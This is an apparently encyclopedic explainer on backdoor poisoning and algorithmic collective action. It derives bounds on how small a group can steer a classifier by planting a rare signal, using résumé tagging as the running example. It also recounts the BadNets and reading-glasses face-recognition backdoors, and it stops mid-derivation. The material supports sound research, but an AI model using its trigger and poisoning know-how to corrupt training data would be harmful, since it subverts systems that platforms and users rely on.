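# Planting a hidden signal in training data to steer a classifier

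## What does it mean to plant a signal in training data?

Planting a signal is a way to steer a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. A group that supplies part of the data adds the same inconspicuous feature to each of its examples and gives them all the same chosen label. If the system learns the association, anyone can later get that label by adding the feature to an input, more or less regardless of what else the input contains. Security researchers call the technique backdoor poisoning and study it as an attack. In newer work on online platforms, researchers study it as a form of collective action that workers or customers might use to influence a company's algorithm.

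Suppose a platform where freelancers post résumés uses software to tag each one with skills, such as "web developer" or "database administrator". The software learns to do this from résumés that already have tags. Some freelancers agree to put an unusual dash, which hardly anyone else uses, after every twentieth word and to list "web developer" as their skill, whatever work they really do. A human reader would barely notice the dashes. The platform then trains its software on a pool that includes these résumés. Nearly every résumé with the dash is tagged "web developer", and the software learns this pattern as it would any other. After that, a database administrator who puts the dash throughout her résumé is tagged as a web developer.

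Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) built their experiments around this case in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. The researchers altered résumés themselves, using a collection of nearly 30,000 from a real gig platform, and no freelancers took part. They report consistent success with fewer than 125 altered résumés in a training set of 25,000.

### Classifiers and the data behind them

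A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label $y$ from a fixed list. The input might be the text of a résumé or the pixels of a photograph, and its measurable properties are called features. At training time, the platform runs a learning algorithm on many example pairs $(x, y)$ to find a function that reproduces their labels well. At test time, the platform applies that function to new inputs whose labels it does not know. The theory assumes one label per input, which slightly simplifies the résumé case, where the tagging software could attach up to ten skills to one person.

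The base distribution, $P_0$, is the distribution examples and labels would have if nobody altered the data. It determines how common each kind of input is and how often each label goes with it.

Labels are rarely certain given the input. If 60% of people with a certain kind of résumé are web developers and 40% are software developers, a classifier does best by always answering "web developer" for that kind of résumé, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that chooses the most probable label for every input is Bayes-optimal. In symbols, $f(x) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x)$, where $P$ is the distribution that the platform trains on.

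Hardt and colleagues start from a platform that knows $P$ exactly and deploys the Bayes-optimal classifier. No real company is in that position, so they add a tolerance. A classifier is $\varepsilon$-suboptimal if it makes the best prediction for some distribution whose label probabilities, at each input, lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. (The distance here is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier, while at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ every classifier qualifies. In this model, a better learner makes the group's task easier, because a platform that follows its data faithfully also follows the altered part.

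### The mixture model

The group that alters its own training examples according to an agreed rule is the collective. Its size $\alpha$ is the fraction of the training population that belongs to it, so 50 freelancers out of 10,000 make $\alpha = 0.5\%$. The platform cannot tell members from anyone else, and it trains on a blend of the two groups' data:

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha) P_0.$$

The formula describes how the platform gets one training example from a randomly chosen person. With probability $1-\alpha$, the person is an outsider and the platform receives their example unchanged. With probability $\alpha$, the person is a member of the collective and the platform receives an example altered by the collective's rule. $P^*$ is the distribution of those altered examples.

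To plant a signal, each member changes both the input and the label. The member applies a signal function $g$, which turns an input $x$ into $g(x)$, the same input with the signal added, and replaces the true label $y$ with the target label $y^*$, the one the collective wants the classifier to give. A member who would have submitted $(x, y)$ submits $(g(x), y^*)$ instead. Members who cannot change their labels need a different rule and generally a larger group.

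The signal set, $X^* = \{g(x) : x \in X\}$, contains all the inputs that $g$ can produce. In the running example, it contains every possible résumé with the dash after each twentieth word. Hardt and colleagues also mention an invisible watermark in a video, with "high quality" as the target label. The definition also covers signals that aren't hidden. In another of their examples, an altruistic collective wants a good outcome for a vulnerable group, and its signal function replaces a member's input with that of a randomly chosen person from the group. The signal is then whatever people in that group look like in the data.

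In an example with invented numbers, 50 of the 10,000 freelancers plant the dash, and it also appears by accident in 10 of the other 9,950 résumés, 4 of which belong to web developers. The training pool then holds 60 résumés with the dash, and 54 of them carry the web-developer tag. A classifier using only the dash would be most accurate if it predicted "web developer" whenever the dash was present. A small collective can therefore succeed if its signal is rare in ordinary data, because its members make up most of the signal's users even though they are a tiny share of the platform.

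The formula also assumes that members resemble everyone else before they change anything, because $P^*$ comes from applying the rule to draws from $P_0$. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, call this the neutrality assumption. They consider it reasonable when people join for reasons unrelated to their data, and less so when the data themselves bring people together, as might happen if most recruits were junior web designers. Their guarantees still hold when the assumption fails, with a correction proportional to the distance between the members' data and the population's. For planting with changed labels, the damage is probably modest, since the rule overwrites every label and only the mix of inputs can be unrepresentative.

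The model also idealises $P$ as a distribution rather than a dataset. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) reworks the model for $n$ members among $N$ people, partly because a real collective does not know $P_0$ and has to estimate its chances from its members' pooled data. The members want that estimate before they act, since altering their data can carry a personal risk.

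### What counts as success

The collective's success rate is the probability that an input drawn from the base distribution gets the target label once somebody adds the signal:

$$S(\alpha) = \Pr_{x \sim P_0}\left[f(g(x)) = y^*\right].$$

To estimate it, one inserts the dash into ordinary résumés that were not used in training, runs the classifier on them, and counts how often it predicts "web developer". The dashes in the training data only make the effect possible. The collective benefits at test time, when someone who wants the label adds the signal to a new input. That person need not have been a member, but a freelancer who leaves the dash out gets no benefit.

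The success rate includes every input that ends up with the target label, even those that would have had it anyway. In the résumé collection, the label "software developer" applies to about half of all people, so a collective that targeted it would start with a fairly high success rate before altering any résumés.

$S$ also includes no penalty for making the classifier worse in general. A classifier that answered "web developer" to everything would score 100%, but no one would regard that as a hidden signal. Ordinary inputs should keep the labels they would have got before, and under the idealised model they do. The collective contributes no examples outside the signal set, so for any résumé $x$ without the dashes, $P(x, y) = (1-\alpha)P_0(x, y)$ for every label $y$. The factor $1-\alpha$ shrinks all the labels' probabilities equally, so their order doesn't change and the Bayes-optimal classifier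 gives the same answer as if the collective did not exist. This argument does not strictly cover a trained neural network, which generalises from some inputs to others, so experimenters have to check accuracy on unaltered inputs separately.

The critical mass $\alpha^*$ is the smallest collective size that reaches a given success rate, such as 90%. Below some size, a collective alters too few examples to outweigh the rest of the data. Hardt and colleagues say they study groups because one person on a large platform contributes a tiny fraction of the training data and has almost no systematic effect on the model.

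### Two origins

People were tampering with training data before either of the literatures that now study planted signals existed. For example, attackers corrupted the training data of early spam filters so that the filters would block legitimate mail. Such attacks damage a system's general performance, so the operator is likely to notice them.

In 2017 two groups of security researchers described attacks that are harder to notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network. A dishonest trainer can return a network that works well on normal inputs but fails on inputs with a secret trigger. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a classifier for US street signs labelled stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage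 point. The network has to stay accurate on clean images because the customer tests it on held-out data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low.

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the existing training data and can only slip in a few extra examples, as a single corrupt employee on a data-collection team might. The target was face recognition. In one version, the trigger was a particular pair of reading glasses, and anyone wearing them would be recognized as a chosen person with access to the building. About 50 added examples, in a training set of around 600,000, produced a success rate above 90%. This setup is close to the model above. The trigger is the signal, the person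 to impersonate is the target label, and their attack success rate is the probability that an input with the trigger gets the target label. Unlike $S$, their definition of the attacker's goal also includes high accuracy on untouched inputs.

The other origin is research on the bargaining position of people who supply the data that companies depend on. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) define data leverage as the power that comes from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data. A group exerts it by harming a company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either. Its methods include withholding or deleting data, which they call a data strike, and poisoning data. They criticized research on poisoning for focusing almost entirely on security, when the same methods also affect the balance of power between users and technology companies.

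Hardt and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically and changed its emphasis. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe data leverage in the earlier work as a way to make lucrative technologies less effective. A collective that plants a signal instead changes one part of the technology's behavior and leaves the rest working. The main example also changed, from the intruder with the reading glasses to gig workers, whose access to jobs depends on how software scores and ranks them.

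The two traditions use almost the same technique. In both, someone ties a rare feature to a label during training and uses the feature at test time, and the mixture $P$ is the same whoever produced the altered part. Results from one literature about how many altered examples suffice can therefore be used in the other, with some care over differences in set-up. Chen and colleagues' attacker adds new examples to an intact dataset, whereas members of a collective alter examples they would have contributed anyway.

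Backdoor attacks and collective action differ in who plants the signal. In the security papers, one attacker or a small conspiracy works with data or a training process that someone else relies on. In the collective-action papers, many individuals each control one data point, their own, which Gauthier and colleagues single out as the idea's distinguishing feature. An attacker needs no one's agreement and can keep the trigger secret, whereas a collective has to recruit and coordinate members and tell them all what the signal is, which presumably makes secrecy much harder. The goals typically differ too. The backdoor attacker wants to get into a building or make a car miss a stop sign, while Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because members pursue legitimate interests that happen to diverge from the firm's. Whether a platform or its other users should accept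 that description depends on who gains and who loses, which the model does not include.

### Erasing a signal and altering inputs at test time

A collective can also use training data to remove an association, which Hardt and colleagues call erasing a signal. For example, video makers might want a ranking system to ignore a video's length. Then $g(x)$ is the video's description with the length blanked out, and success means $f(x) = f(g(x))$, the same answer with or without the length. Members leave their inputs unchanged and replace each label with the one most likely given $g(x)$, so they need statistics about the base distribution that aren't needed to plant a signal. If this works, it applies to everyone's inputs, and nobody has to add anything at test time.

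The reverse arrangement leaves training untouched. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) describes a platform whose image classifier is already fixed and makes more mistakes on some classes than on others. Members of a group pool their queries to the classifier, train a copy of it on the answers, and use the copy to compute one faint pattern per class that pushes images towards their correct label. Each affected user then adds the pattern to her own pictures before uploading them. This method relies on sensitivities the model already has. A planted signal can be any feature the group chooses, because the model learns what it means from the altered examples. However, planting a signal works only if the platform trains on the altered data, which Bhange and colleagues point out users rarely control.

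## Why can a small group succeed if its signal is rare?

In the example with 50 members and ten accidental users of the dash, the members could decide what the dash meant because hardly anyone else was using it. Hardt and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose the platform deploys the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the members both add the signal and change their labels, which is the feature–label strategy. Then

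$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi .$$

Here $\xi$ is the fraction of outsiders who happen to carry the signal, and $\Delta$ measures how strongly ordinary data contradict the target label. Since $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the number of outsiders per member, multiplying it by $\xi$ gives the number of accidental carriers per member. The collective loses at most this fraction of its success, and less if $\Delta$ is below 1. With ten accidental carriers and 50 members, the loss is at most 10/50, so the success rate is at least 80%. The size of the rest of the platform doesn't matter, because data without the signal don't affect which label the classifier associates with it.

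### Rarity and the suboptimality gap

The number $\xi$ is an upper bound on $P_0(X^*)$, the probability that an ordinary input already lies in the signal set. Such a signal is "$\xi$-unique" in the papers' terminology, and a smaller $\xi$ means a rarer signal. Rarity depends on this probability, not on how many distinct inputs the signal function can produce. There are as many possible résumés with a dash after every twentieth word as there are résumés, but the signal is still rare if almost nobody writes that way unprompted.

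Rare features are easy to find in text. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The model in the résumé experiments has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and Hardt and colleagues report that thousands of them never occur in the résumé collection. Any of those would have worked as a signal with $\xi$ close to zero.

The suboptimality gap $\Delta$ starts from a comparison at each input $x$ in the signal set:

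$$\Delta_x = \max_y P_0(y \mid x) - P_0(y^* \mid x), \qquad \Delta = \max_{x \in X^*} \Delta_x .$$

Suppose that, among ordinary people with a certain dashed résumé, 50% are software developers and 30% are web developers. For a collective that targets "web developer", the gap at that résumé is 0.2. For one that targets "software developer", it is zero, since the classifier would give that answer anyway. If the gap is zero throughout the signal set, the theorem guarantees complete success to a collective of any size, because the classifier would give the target label to every résumé in the set without the collective's help.

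Because $\Delta$ is a maximum, a single unfavourable input can determine it. If the target is "web developer", one dashed résumé that always belongs to a database administrator is enough to make $\Delta = 1$. With long texts, where hardly any two people submit the same one, 1 is probably the only sensible value to assume. But $\Delta$ enters the bound only through the product $\Delta\xi$, so a group can succeed even when $\Delta = 1$ if its signal is rare enough. Such a group can attach the signal to any label, including one that makes no sense for most of the people who will use the signal.

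### The contest at a single input

The proof begins with one input $x$ from the signal set. A Bayes-optimal classifier gives $x$ whichever label has the largest joint probability $P(x,y)$ in the training distribution. Every member whose altered example has the input $x$ also has the label $y^*$, so members add only to the target label's total:

$$P(x,y^*) = \alpha P^*(x) + (1-\alpha)\,P_0(x)\,P_0(y^* \mid x).$$

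$P^*(x)$ is the probability that an altered example has exactly this input. Any other label $y$ gets its support from outsiders alone:

$$P(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,P_0(x)\,P_0(y \mid x).$$

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the target label wins whenever

$$\alpha P^*(x) > (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_x\,P_0(x).$$

The left side is the weight of the members at $x$, and the right side is the lead they have to overturn. Suppose that six members and ten outsiders all submit the same dashed résumé, and that three of the outsiders are web developers and seven are database administrators. Among the outsiders alone, "database administrator" leads by four. With the six members added, "web developer" wins nine to seven. The members succeed even though outsiders outnumber them at this input, because some of the outsiders already have the target label.

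### From one input to a success rate

Before the members altered anything, their data looked like everyone else's. Adding the signal to a random ordinary input therefore gives the same distribution of inputs as the collective's altered examples have, and

$$S(\alpha) = \Pr_{x\sim P_0}[f(g(x)) = y^*] = \Pr_{x \sim P^*}[f(x) = y^*].$$

This step relies on the neutrality assumption, because a collective made up mostly of junior designers might steer the classifier only on junior designers' résumés.

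The success rate is thus at least the probability, under $P^*$, that the members win the contest at $x$. Dividing the contest condition by $\alpha P^*(x)$ puts it in the form $t(x) > 0$, where

$$t(x) = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_0(x)}{P^*(x)}\,\Delta_x .$$

Each input counts as 1 if $t(x)$ is positive and as 0 if it is not. Hardt and colleagues replace this yes-or-no value by $t(x)$ itself. The replacement is safe because $t(x)$ is never greater than 1. Where the members win, the true value is 1 and $t(x)$ is at most that. Where the condition fails, the true value is at least 0 and $t(x)$ is zero or negative. The average of $t(x)$ is therefore a lower bound on the success rate:

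$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \sum_{x \in X^*} P^*(x)\,\frac{P_0(x)}{P^*(x)}\,\Delta_x = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \sum_{x \in X^*} P_0(x)\,\Delta_x .$$

The $P^*(x)$ terms cancel. Each $\Delta_x$ is at most $\Delta$, and the probabilities $P_0(x)$ add up to at most $\xi$ over the signal set, so the last sum is at most $\Delta\xi$, which proves the theorem. Because $P^*(x)$ cancels, the guarantee does not depend on how the members' résumés are spread over the signal set, and it is the same whether the résumés are very varied or nearly identical.

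### A platform with 100,000 résumés

Take a platform that trains on 100,000 résumés. One ordinary résumé in a thousand already carries the signal ($\xi = 0.001$), and the target label is as implausible as it can be ($\Delta = 1$). If 1,000 freelancers join the collective, then $\alpha = 1\%$, and about 99 of the 99,000 outsiders use the signal by accident. The theorem gives

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{0.99}{0.01}\times 0.001 = 0.901 .$$

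One per cent of the population can thus be sure of controlling the label of at least 90% of inputs that carry the signal.

Solving the bound for $\alpha$ gives the critical mass, the size that guarantees a chosen success rate $S^*$:

$$\alpha^* \le \frac{\Delta\xi}{1 - S^* + \Delta\xi} .$$

To guarantee 90% success, the group must make up $0.001/0.101$, or 0.99%, of the population, which is about 990 people. To guarantee 99%, it must make up $0.001/0.011$, or 9.1%, which is about 9,090 people. Members have to outnumber accidental users of the signal ten to one for 90% success and a hundred to one for 99%. A rarer signal lets a much smaller group reach the same success rates. If only one ordinary résumé in ten thousand carries the signal, about 100 members are enough for 90% and about 990 for 99%.

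The formula gives an upper limit on the critical mass. Under the assumptions, a collective of that size will succeed, but a smaller one may too.

### How much smaller could the group be?

The group could be much smaller in some cases. Suppose the signal function replaces every résumé with the same text, so that the signal set contains a single input. The target label then has to win on only that input. With 100 members, it narrowly wins, because the expected number of accidental users among the other 99,900 people is 99.9. Since everyone who uses the signal submits the same text, the success rate jumps from zero to 100%. The theorem guarantees a success rate of only 0.1% for a group of this size.

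The gap comes from the step that replaces a yes-or-no outcome with $t(x)$. With 100 members, $t(x)$ is 0.001. Any positive value means complete success in this example, but the linear bound counts this value as only 0.001.

Most signals have more than one possible input, so the success rate rises in several steps. Gauthier and colleagues say each input in the signal set has its own resistance to planting, which depends on how many members and how many outsiders share that input. As the collective grows, it overcomes the resistance of one input after another. Gauthier and colleagues keep the yes-or-no condition at every input in their bounds, and they report that these bounds are tighter than those of Hardt and colleagues, even with unlimited data.

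An example with invented numbers shows the steps and the slack. Every résumé on the platform follows one of three templates, used by 60%, 30% and 10% of people. Adding the signal to these templates gives three inputs, which already occur in 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.06% of ordinary résumés respectively. So $\xi$ is again 0.001, and $\Delta_x$ is 1 for each input.

| Members out of 100,000 | Actual success rate | Success rate the theorem guarantees |
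|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | none |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 597 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90.1% |
| 9,091 | 100% | 99.0% |

A group of 17 members is enough to win the template most popular with members, which few people use by accident. Winning the least popular template takes a group of 597, because few members use it and it has most of the accidental users.

The linear bound is still the best guarantee possible for someone who knows only $\alpha$, $\xi$ and $\Delta$, because in the worst case each accidental user cancels one member. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of résumé, with one member for each kind, and each of the 99 accidental users has exactly the same dashed résumé as a different member, but another label. If the classifier resolves all 99 ties against the collective, the success rate is exactly 0.901. A collective that also knew which résumés the accidental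 users had could usually guarantee a higher success rate.

### What happens when nothing is rare

A comparison with erasing, where a collective tries to make the classifier ignore a feature, shows how much of the work rarity does. For an optimal classifier, Hardt and colleagues prove that erasing succeeds at a rate of at least

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau .$$

The number $\tau$ measures how informative the feature is. It is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in any label's probability when the feature is hidden. Suppose hiding a video's length makes this largest change five percentage points on average, so $\tau = 0.05$. The critical mass for 90% success is then $0.1/(0.1 + 0.1)$, or half the population. For planting a signal with $\xi = 0.001$, it was under 1%.

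The two bounds have the same form and nearly the same proof. Members who erase a feature leave their inputs unchanged, so at every input outsiders outnumber them by the same factor as on the platform as a whole. But members who plant a signal move their examples to a part of the input space with hardly any outsiders. The ratio $P_0(x)/P^*(x)$ in the formula for $t(x)$ therefore equals 1 for erasing and can be tiny for planting.

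Battiloro and colleagues make the same point when discussing a related goal, breaking an existing link between a signal and a label. A collective that plants a signal can choose a rare or artificial feature, for which data from people outside the collective offers negligible resistance. To break a link, a collective has to overcome the support the link already has in these outsiders' data, which grows with their number.

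### A signal that nobody else uses

If $\xi = 0$, the bound is $S \ge 1$ for every $\alpha$ above zero, so in the model even one freelancer in a million could make the classifier predict the target label on every input with the signal. The model assumes that the platform knows the distribution $P$ exactly. In $P$, every input with the signal comes from the collective and has the target label, so the best prediction for these inputs is the target label, however rare they are.

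The conclusion fails with a finite dataset, because the sample may not include anyone from the collective. If the collective is one millionth of the population and the platform trains on a random sample of 25,000 people, the sample has about a 97.5% chance of containing no members, and therefore no examples of the signal. Even if one member is included, a single example may not be enough for a real learning algorithm, so the minimum number of examples is a separate question.

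It is also hard for the members to know that $\xi$ is zero. Suppose they pool 1,000 of their own unaltered résumés and find no trace of the signal. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size), they can be 95% confident only that $\xi$ is below about 0.003. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\xi$ at 0.003, the critical mass for 90% success is 2.9%. A small group may well have a signal that is rare enough but be unable to prove it. General knowledge can help, since a symbol that no keyboard produces is presumably rare even if a sample of 1,000 is too small to confirm it.

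### From exact inputs to new ones

The theorem relies on comparing how often each label appears with one exact input. That comparison is realistic for a form with a few tick boxes, since many people tick the same ones, but a résumé of several hundred words will usually be unique.

Suppose a database administrator adds the dashes to her résumé after the platform has trained its classifier. In the idealised distribution $P$, that exact résumé has some probability, because members are drawn at random from the whole population and one of them could have submitted it. In a real training set, it almost certainly does not occur, so every label has a count of zero for that input and the counts don't favour any of them. A classifier that had only memorised the training set would therefore have no basis for labelling her résumé, even though it would be optimal on every résumé in the set.

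Battiloro and colleagues' definition of a nearly optimal classifier covers only inputs that occur in the training data. Like Gauthier and colleagues, they also assume that the set of possible inputs is finite, and they note that high-dimensional data would need a different kind of argument.

For text and images, then, a planted signal works only if the model generalises from it, learning that the dash goes with "web developer" whatever the other words are. The collective's examples encourage this because its members come from every occupation, so their résumés have little in common except the dash and the label. But the database administrator's résumé is full of terms that went with "database administrator" in thousands of ordinary examples. A model that adds up evidence from separate words has to give the dash enough weight to override all of them. The theorem doesn't account for this competing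 evidence, because in the theorem those ordinary examples are different inputs and have no bearing on hers.

The theorem describes real models more closely if each input is represented only by the features the model distinguishes. Suppose a model detects the unusual dash in a résumé but not the spacing. It then can't distinguish the full signal from a dash anywhere in an ordinary résumé. If the exact pattern occurs in 0.1% of ordinary résumés but the dash occurs in 2%, the relevant $\xi$ is 0.02. With $\Delta = 1$ and a model that uses only the dash, the collective needs about 1,960 members out of 100,000, rather than the 100 implied by the exact pattern's $\xi$. A group that builds its signal from an elaborate arrangement of common symbols may therefore overestimate how rare its signal is to the model. A token that nobody else uses is safer because it remains rare however coarsely the model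 represents the text.

### Classifiers that are only approximately optimal

An $\varepsilon$-suboptimal classifier makes the best predictions for some distribution $P'$ that is only close to $P$ at each input in the signal set. A narrow win for the target label in $P$ then no longer settles the matter, because the order of the labels might be different in $P'$. The target label has to lead by some margin $m$:

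$$P(y^* \mid x) - P(y \mid x) > m \quad \text{for every other label } y.$$

Multiplying by $P(x)$, which is $\alpha P^*(x) + (1-\alpha)P_0(x)$, turns this into a stricter contest. The members now win if

$$\alpha P^*(x) > (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\Delta_x + m}{1-m}\,P_0(x).$$

The rest of the proof is the same as before, except that $(\Delta + m)/(1-m)$ replaces $\Delta$ in the success bound and the critical mass. Both therefore depend on the margin $m$ that a given $\varepsilon$ requires.

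Hardt and colleagues use $m = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ in the August 2024 revision of their paper. This gives

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta + \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot\xi .$$

In the example with 100,000 résumés, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises the constant from 1 to 1.25. The guarantee for 1,000 members falls from 90.1% to 87.6%, and the critical mass for 90% success rises from 0.99% to 1.23%. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the constant goes to infinity and the guarantee disappears. If the signal is rare enough, though, even a mediocre classifier reduces the collective's guarantee only slightly, because $\xi$ multiplies the whole penalty.

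#### The first version and its correction

The 2023 version of the paper had a flat penalty:

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi .$$

In the revision, Hardt and colleagues thank Etienne Gauthier, first author of the statistical collusion paper, for pointing out a mistake in the earlier analysis of suboptimal classifiers. They do not describe the mistake, but the old proof has a visible gap. It requires the target label to lead by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ in the joint probabilities $P(x,y)$. The next step divides this condition by $\alpha P^*(x)$, as in the derivation of $t(x)$. Because $\alpha P^*(x)$ is so small, the penalty should become much larger, but in the final formula it is still $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

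For example, suppose the collective is 1% of the population, nobody else uses its signal, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If only the overall joint distributions must be close, $P'$ may differ from $P$ on 5% of the data. That is enough to relabel all of the collective's examples, so a classifier that ignores the collective still counts as $\varepsilon$-suboptimal. The true success rate can then be zero, while the 2023 formula gives 94.7%. The revision avoids this by requiring the label probabilities to be close at each input, so that $P'$ cannot concentrate all of its permitted difference from $P$ on the signal.

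#### A remaining gap

The revised proof has a problem of its own, in the lemma that supplies the margin (Lemma 11 in the paper). The lemma concerns two distributions $P$ and $P'$ whose total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon$. It states that if one event is more probable than another under $P$ by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, it is also the more probable one under $P'$. To prove this, Hardt and colleagues write $P'$ as a mixture,

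$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

for some distribution $Q$. Closeness in total variation does not guarantee that such a $Q$ exists. Battiloro and colleagues acknowledge the point in an appendix: total variation alone does not in general imply the margin $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the standard safe margin is $2\varepsilon$.

The lemma fails in this two-label example, which comes from neither paper. Suppose the labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under $P$, and 0.49 and 0.51 under $P'$. The total variation distance is 0.11. The first label leads by 0.2 under $P$, which is more than $0.11/0.89 \approx 0.124$, so the lemma implies that it still leads under $P'$, but it trails by 0.02. This $P'$ can't be written as the mixture above, because $Q$ would have to give the first label a probability of −0.4.

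The total variation bound guarantees that $P$ and $P'$ share a common part of weight $1-\varepsilon$, and that each has its own remainder. Up to $\varepsilon$ of probability can therefore move from the target label to a rival. Since the rival gains what the target loses, the target's lead can shrink by up to $2\varepsilon$.

The gap also affects the theorem. Take a signal set with a single input, 100 members, and 70 accidental users who all share one other label. The target label accounts for 58.8% of the examples with the signal and the other label for 41.2%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in total variation, these shares can become 48.8% and 51.2% in $P'$, and the best classifier for that $P'$ gives the other label to everyone who uses the signal. The success rate is then zero, but the August 2024 formula guarantees $1 - 0.7 \times 1.25$, or 12.5%. This calculation is also not in the published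 papers, but it takes a few lines to verify.

#### Does the contamination definition repair it?

Battiloro and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the definition. They call a classifier $\varepsilon$-contamination-suboptimal if it makes the best predictions for a distribution of the form $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$, where $R$ can be any distribution. This definition assumes the mixture that Hardt and colleagues tried to derive. The margin $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is then correct, because mixing scales the target label's lead by $1-\varepsilon$ and $R$ can reduce it by at most a further $\varepsilon$. Battiloro and colleagues describe this as the perturbation model that the earlier arguments used implicitly, and say their own results still hold for total variation if $2\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

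The August 2024 theorem is correct as stated if the contamination definition is applied to the label probabilities at each input. Keeping total variation instead means putting $m = 2\varepsilon$ into the general formula, which gives the constant $(\Delta + 2\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table compares the options for the platform with 100,000 résumés, with $\Delta = 1$, $\xi = 0.001$ and, in the last two rows, $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

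| How the label probabilities at each input may differ | Margin $m$ | Constant in place of $\Delta$ | Guarantee for 1,000 members | Critical mass for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $0$ | $\Delta$ | 90% | 0.99% |
| By contamination | $\dfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$ | $\dfrac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta+\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 88% | 1.23% |
| By total variation | $2\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{\Delta+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 85% | 1.48% |

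The constant for total variation is never more than twice the one for contamination, so the error changes the critical mass by a factor of two at most. A collective that relied on the published formula would have been somewhat too optimistic, but a small group can still succeed if its signal is rare. Hardt and colleagues use the same lemma for erasing and for collectives that cannot change labels, so those results need the same adjustment. Gauthier and colleagues define suboptimality by total variation and use the margin $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, so their bound needs it too.

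The repair leaves one gap, because the theorem needs closeness at each input, but Battiloro and colleagues apply contamination to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, as Gauthier and colleagues do with total variation. Under the joint definition, the target label's lead at $x$ must be $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of the entire training population, however few people have the input $x$. For the signal set with one input, $\xi = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this raises the required number of members from 100 to about 1,110. If the altered résumés are spread evenly over 1,000 different texts, no collective gets a guarantee, because even if everybody joined, each text would account for only 0.1% of the data, which is less than the required margin of just over 1%.

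Neither way of measuring $\varepsilon$ fits a real platform very well. Measuring closeness at each input keeps the guarantee strong, but it assumes that the classifier is nearly right on the signal set, which more or less means assuming that it has learned the signal. High overall accuracy doesn't establish this. If 1% of the training data carries the signal, a classifier can be 99% accurate and get every one of those examples wrong. Only training actual models can show whether they learn the signal. Measuring closeness over the whole distribution is nearer to what a platform would do, but the guarantee is then useful only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the collective's share of the data.

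## What can a group achieve if it cannot change labels?

The feature–label strategy works only if members can put the target label on their own examples, and on many platforms they can't. Raters may decide whether a video is high quality, customers may score a driver, and a freelance platform could assign skill tags based on a test instead of the skills people list. Hardt and colleagues expect that adding a signal will often place almost no burden on a member, while changing a label may be hard, burdensome or impossible.

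They therefore also analyse a feature-only strategy, in which members leave every label as it is. A member whose example already has the target label adds the signal, and a member with any other label submits her example unchanged:

$$h(x,y) = \begin{cases} (g(x),\, y^*) & \text{if } y = y^*, \\ (x,\, y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the platform tests people's skills, the members who passed the test as web developers put the dash in their résumés, while the database administrators in the collective do nothing until the platform has trained its classifier.

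Members have to know their labels before they submit anything. Battiloro and colleagues explicitly assume that members can access or compute the label but can't modify it. The assumption fails if, say, raters score a video only after its maker has uploaded it. Adding the signal to every example would not help, because each label would then be about as common among examples with the signal as among similar examples without it.

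### Deriving the bound

Take one input $x^*$ in the signal set, and let $g^{-1}(x^*)$ be all the inputs that turn into $x^*$ when somebody adds the signal. Members who have one of these inputs and the target label all submit $x^*$. If the target label has a probability of at least $p$ at every input, its weight at $x^*$ in the training distribution is

$$P(x^*, y^*) \ge \alpha\, p\, P_0(g^{-1}(x^*)).$$

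Some outsiders may also have $x^*$ with the target label, but the proof ignores their help. People who have $x^*$ with another label submit what they would have submitted anyway, whether or not they belong to the collective. So for every other label $y$,

$$P(x^*, y) = P_0(x^*, y) \le (1-p)\,P_0(x^*).$$

An optimal classifier gives $x^*$ the target label whenever the lower bound on the target label's weight is greater than the upper bound on any other label's weight. From here, the proof follows the one for the feature–label strategy. It replaces the yes-or-no outcome at each $x^*$ by

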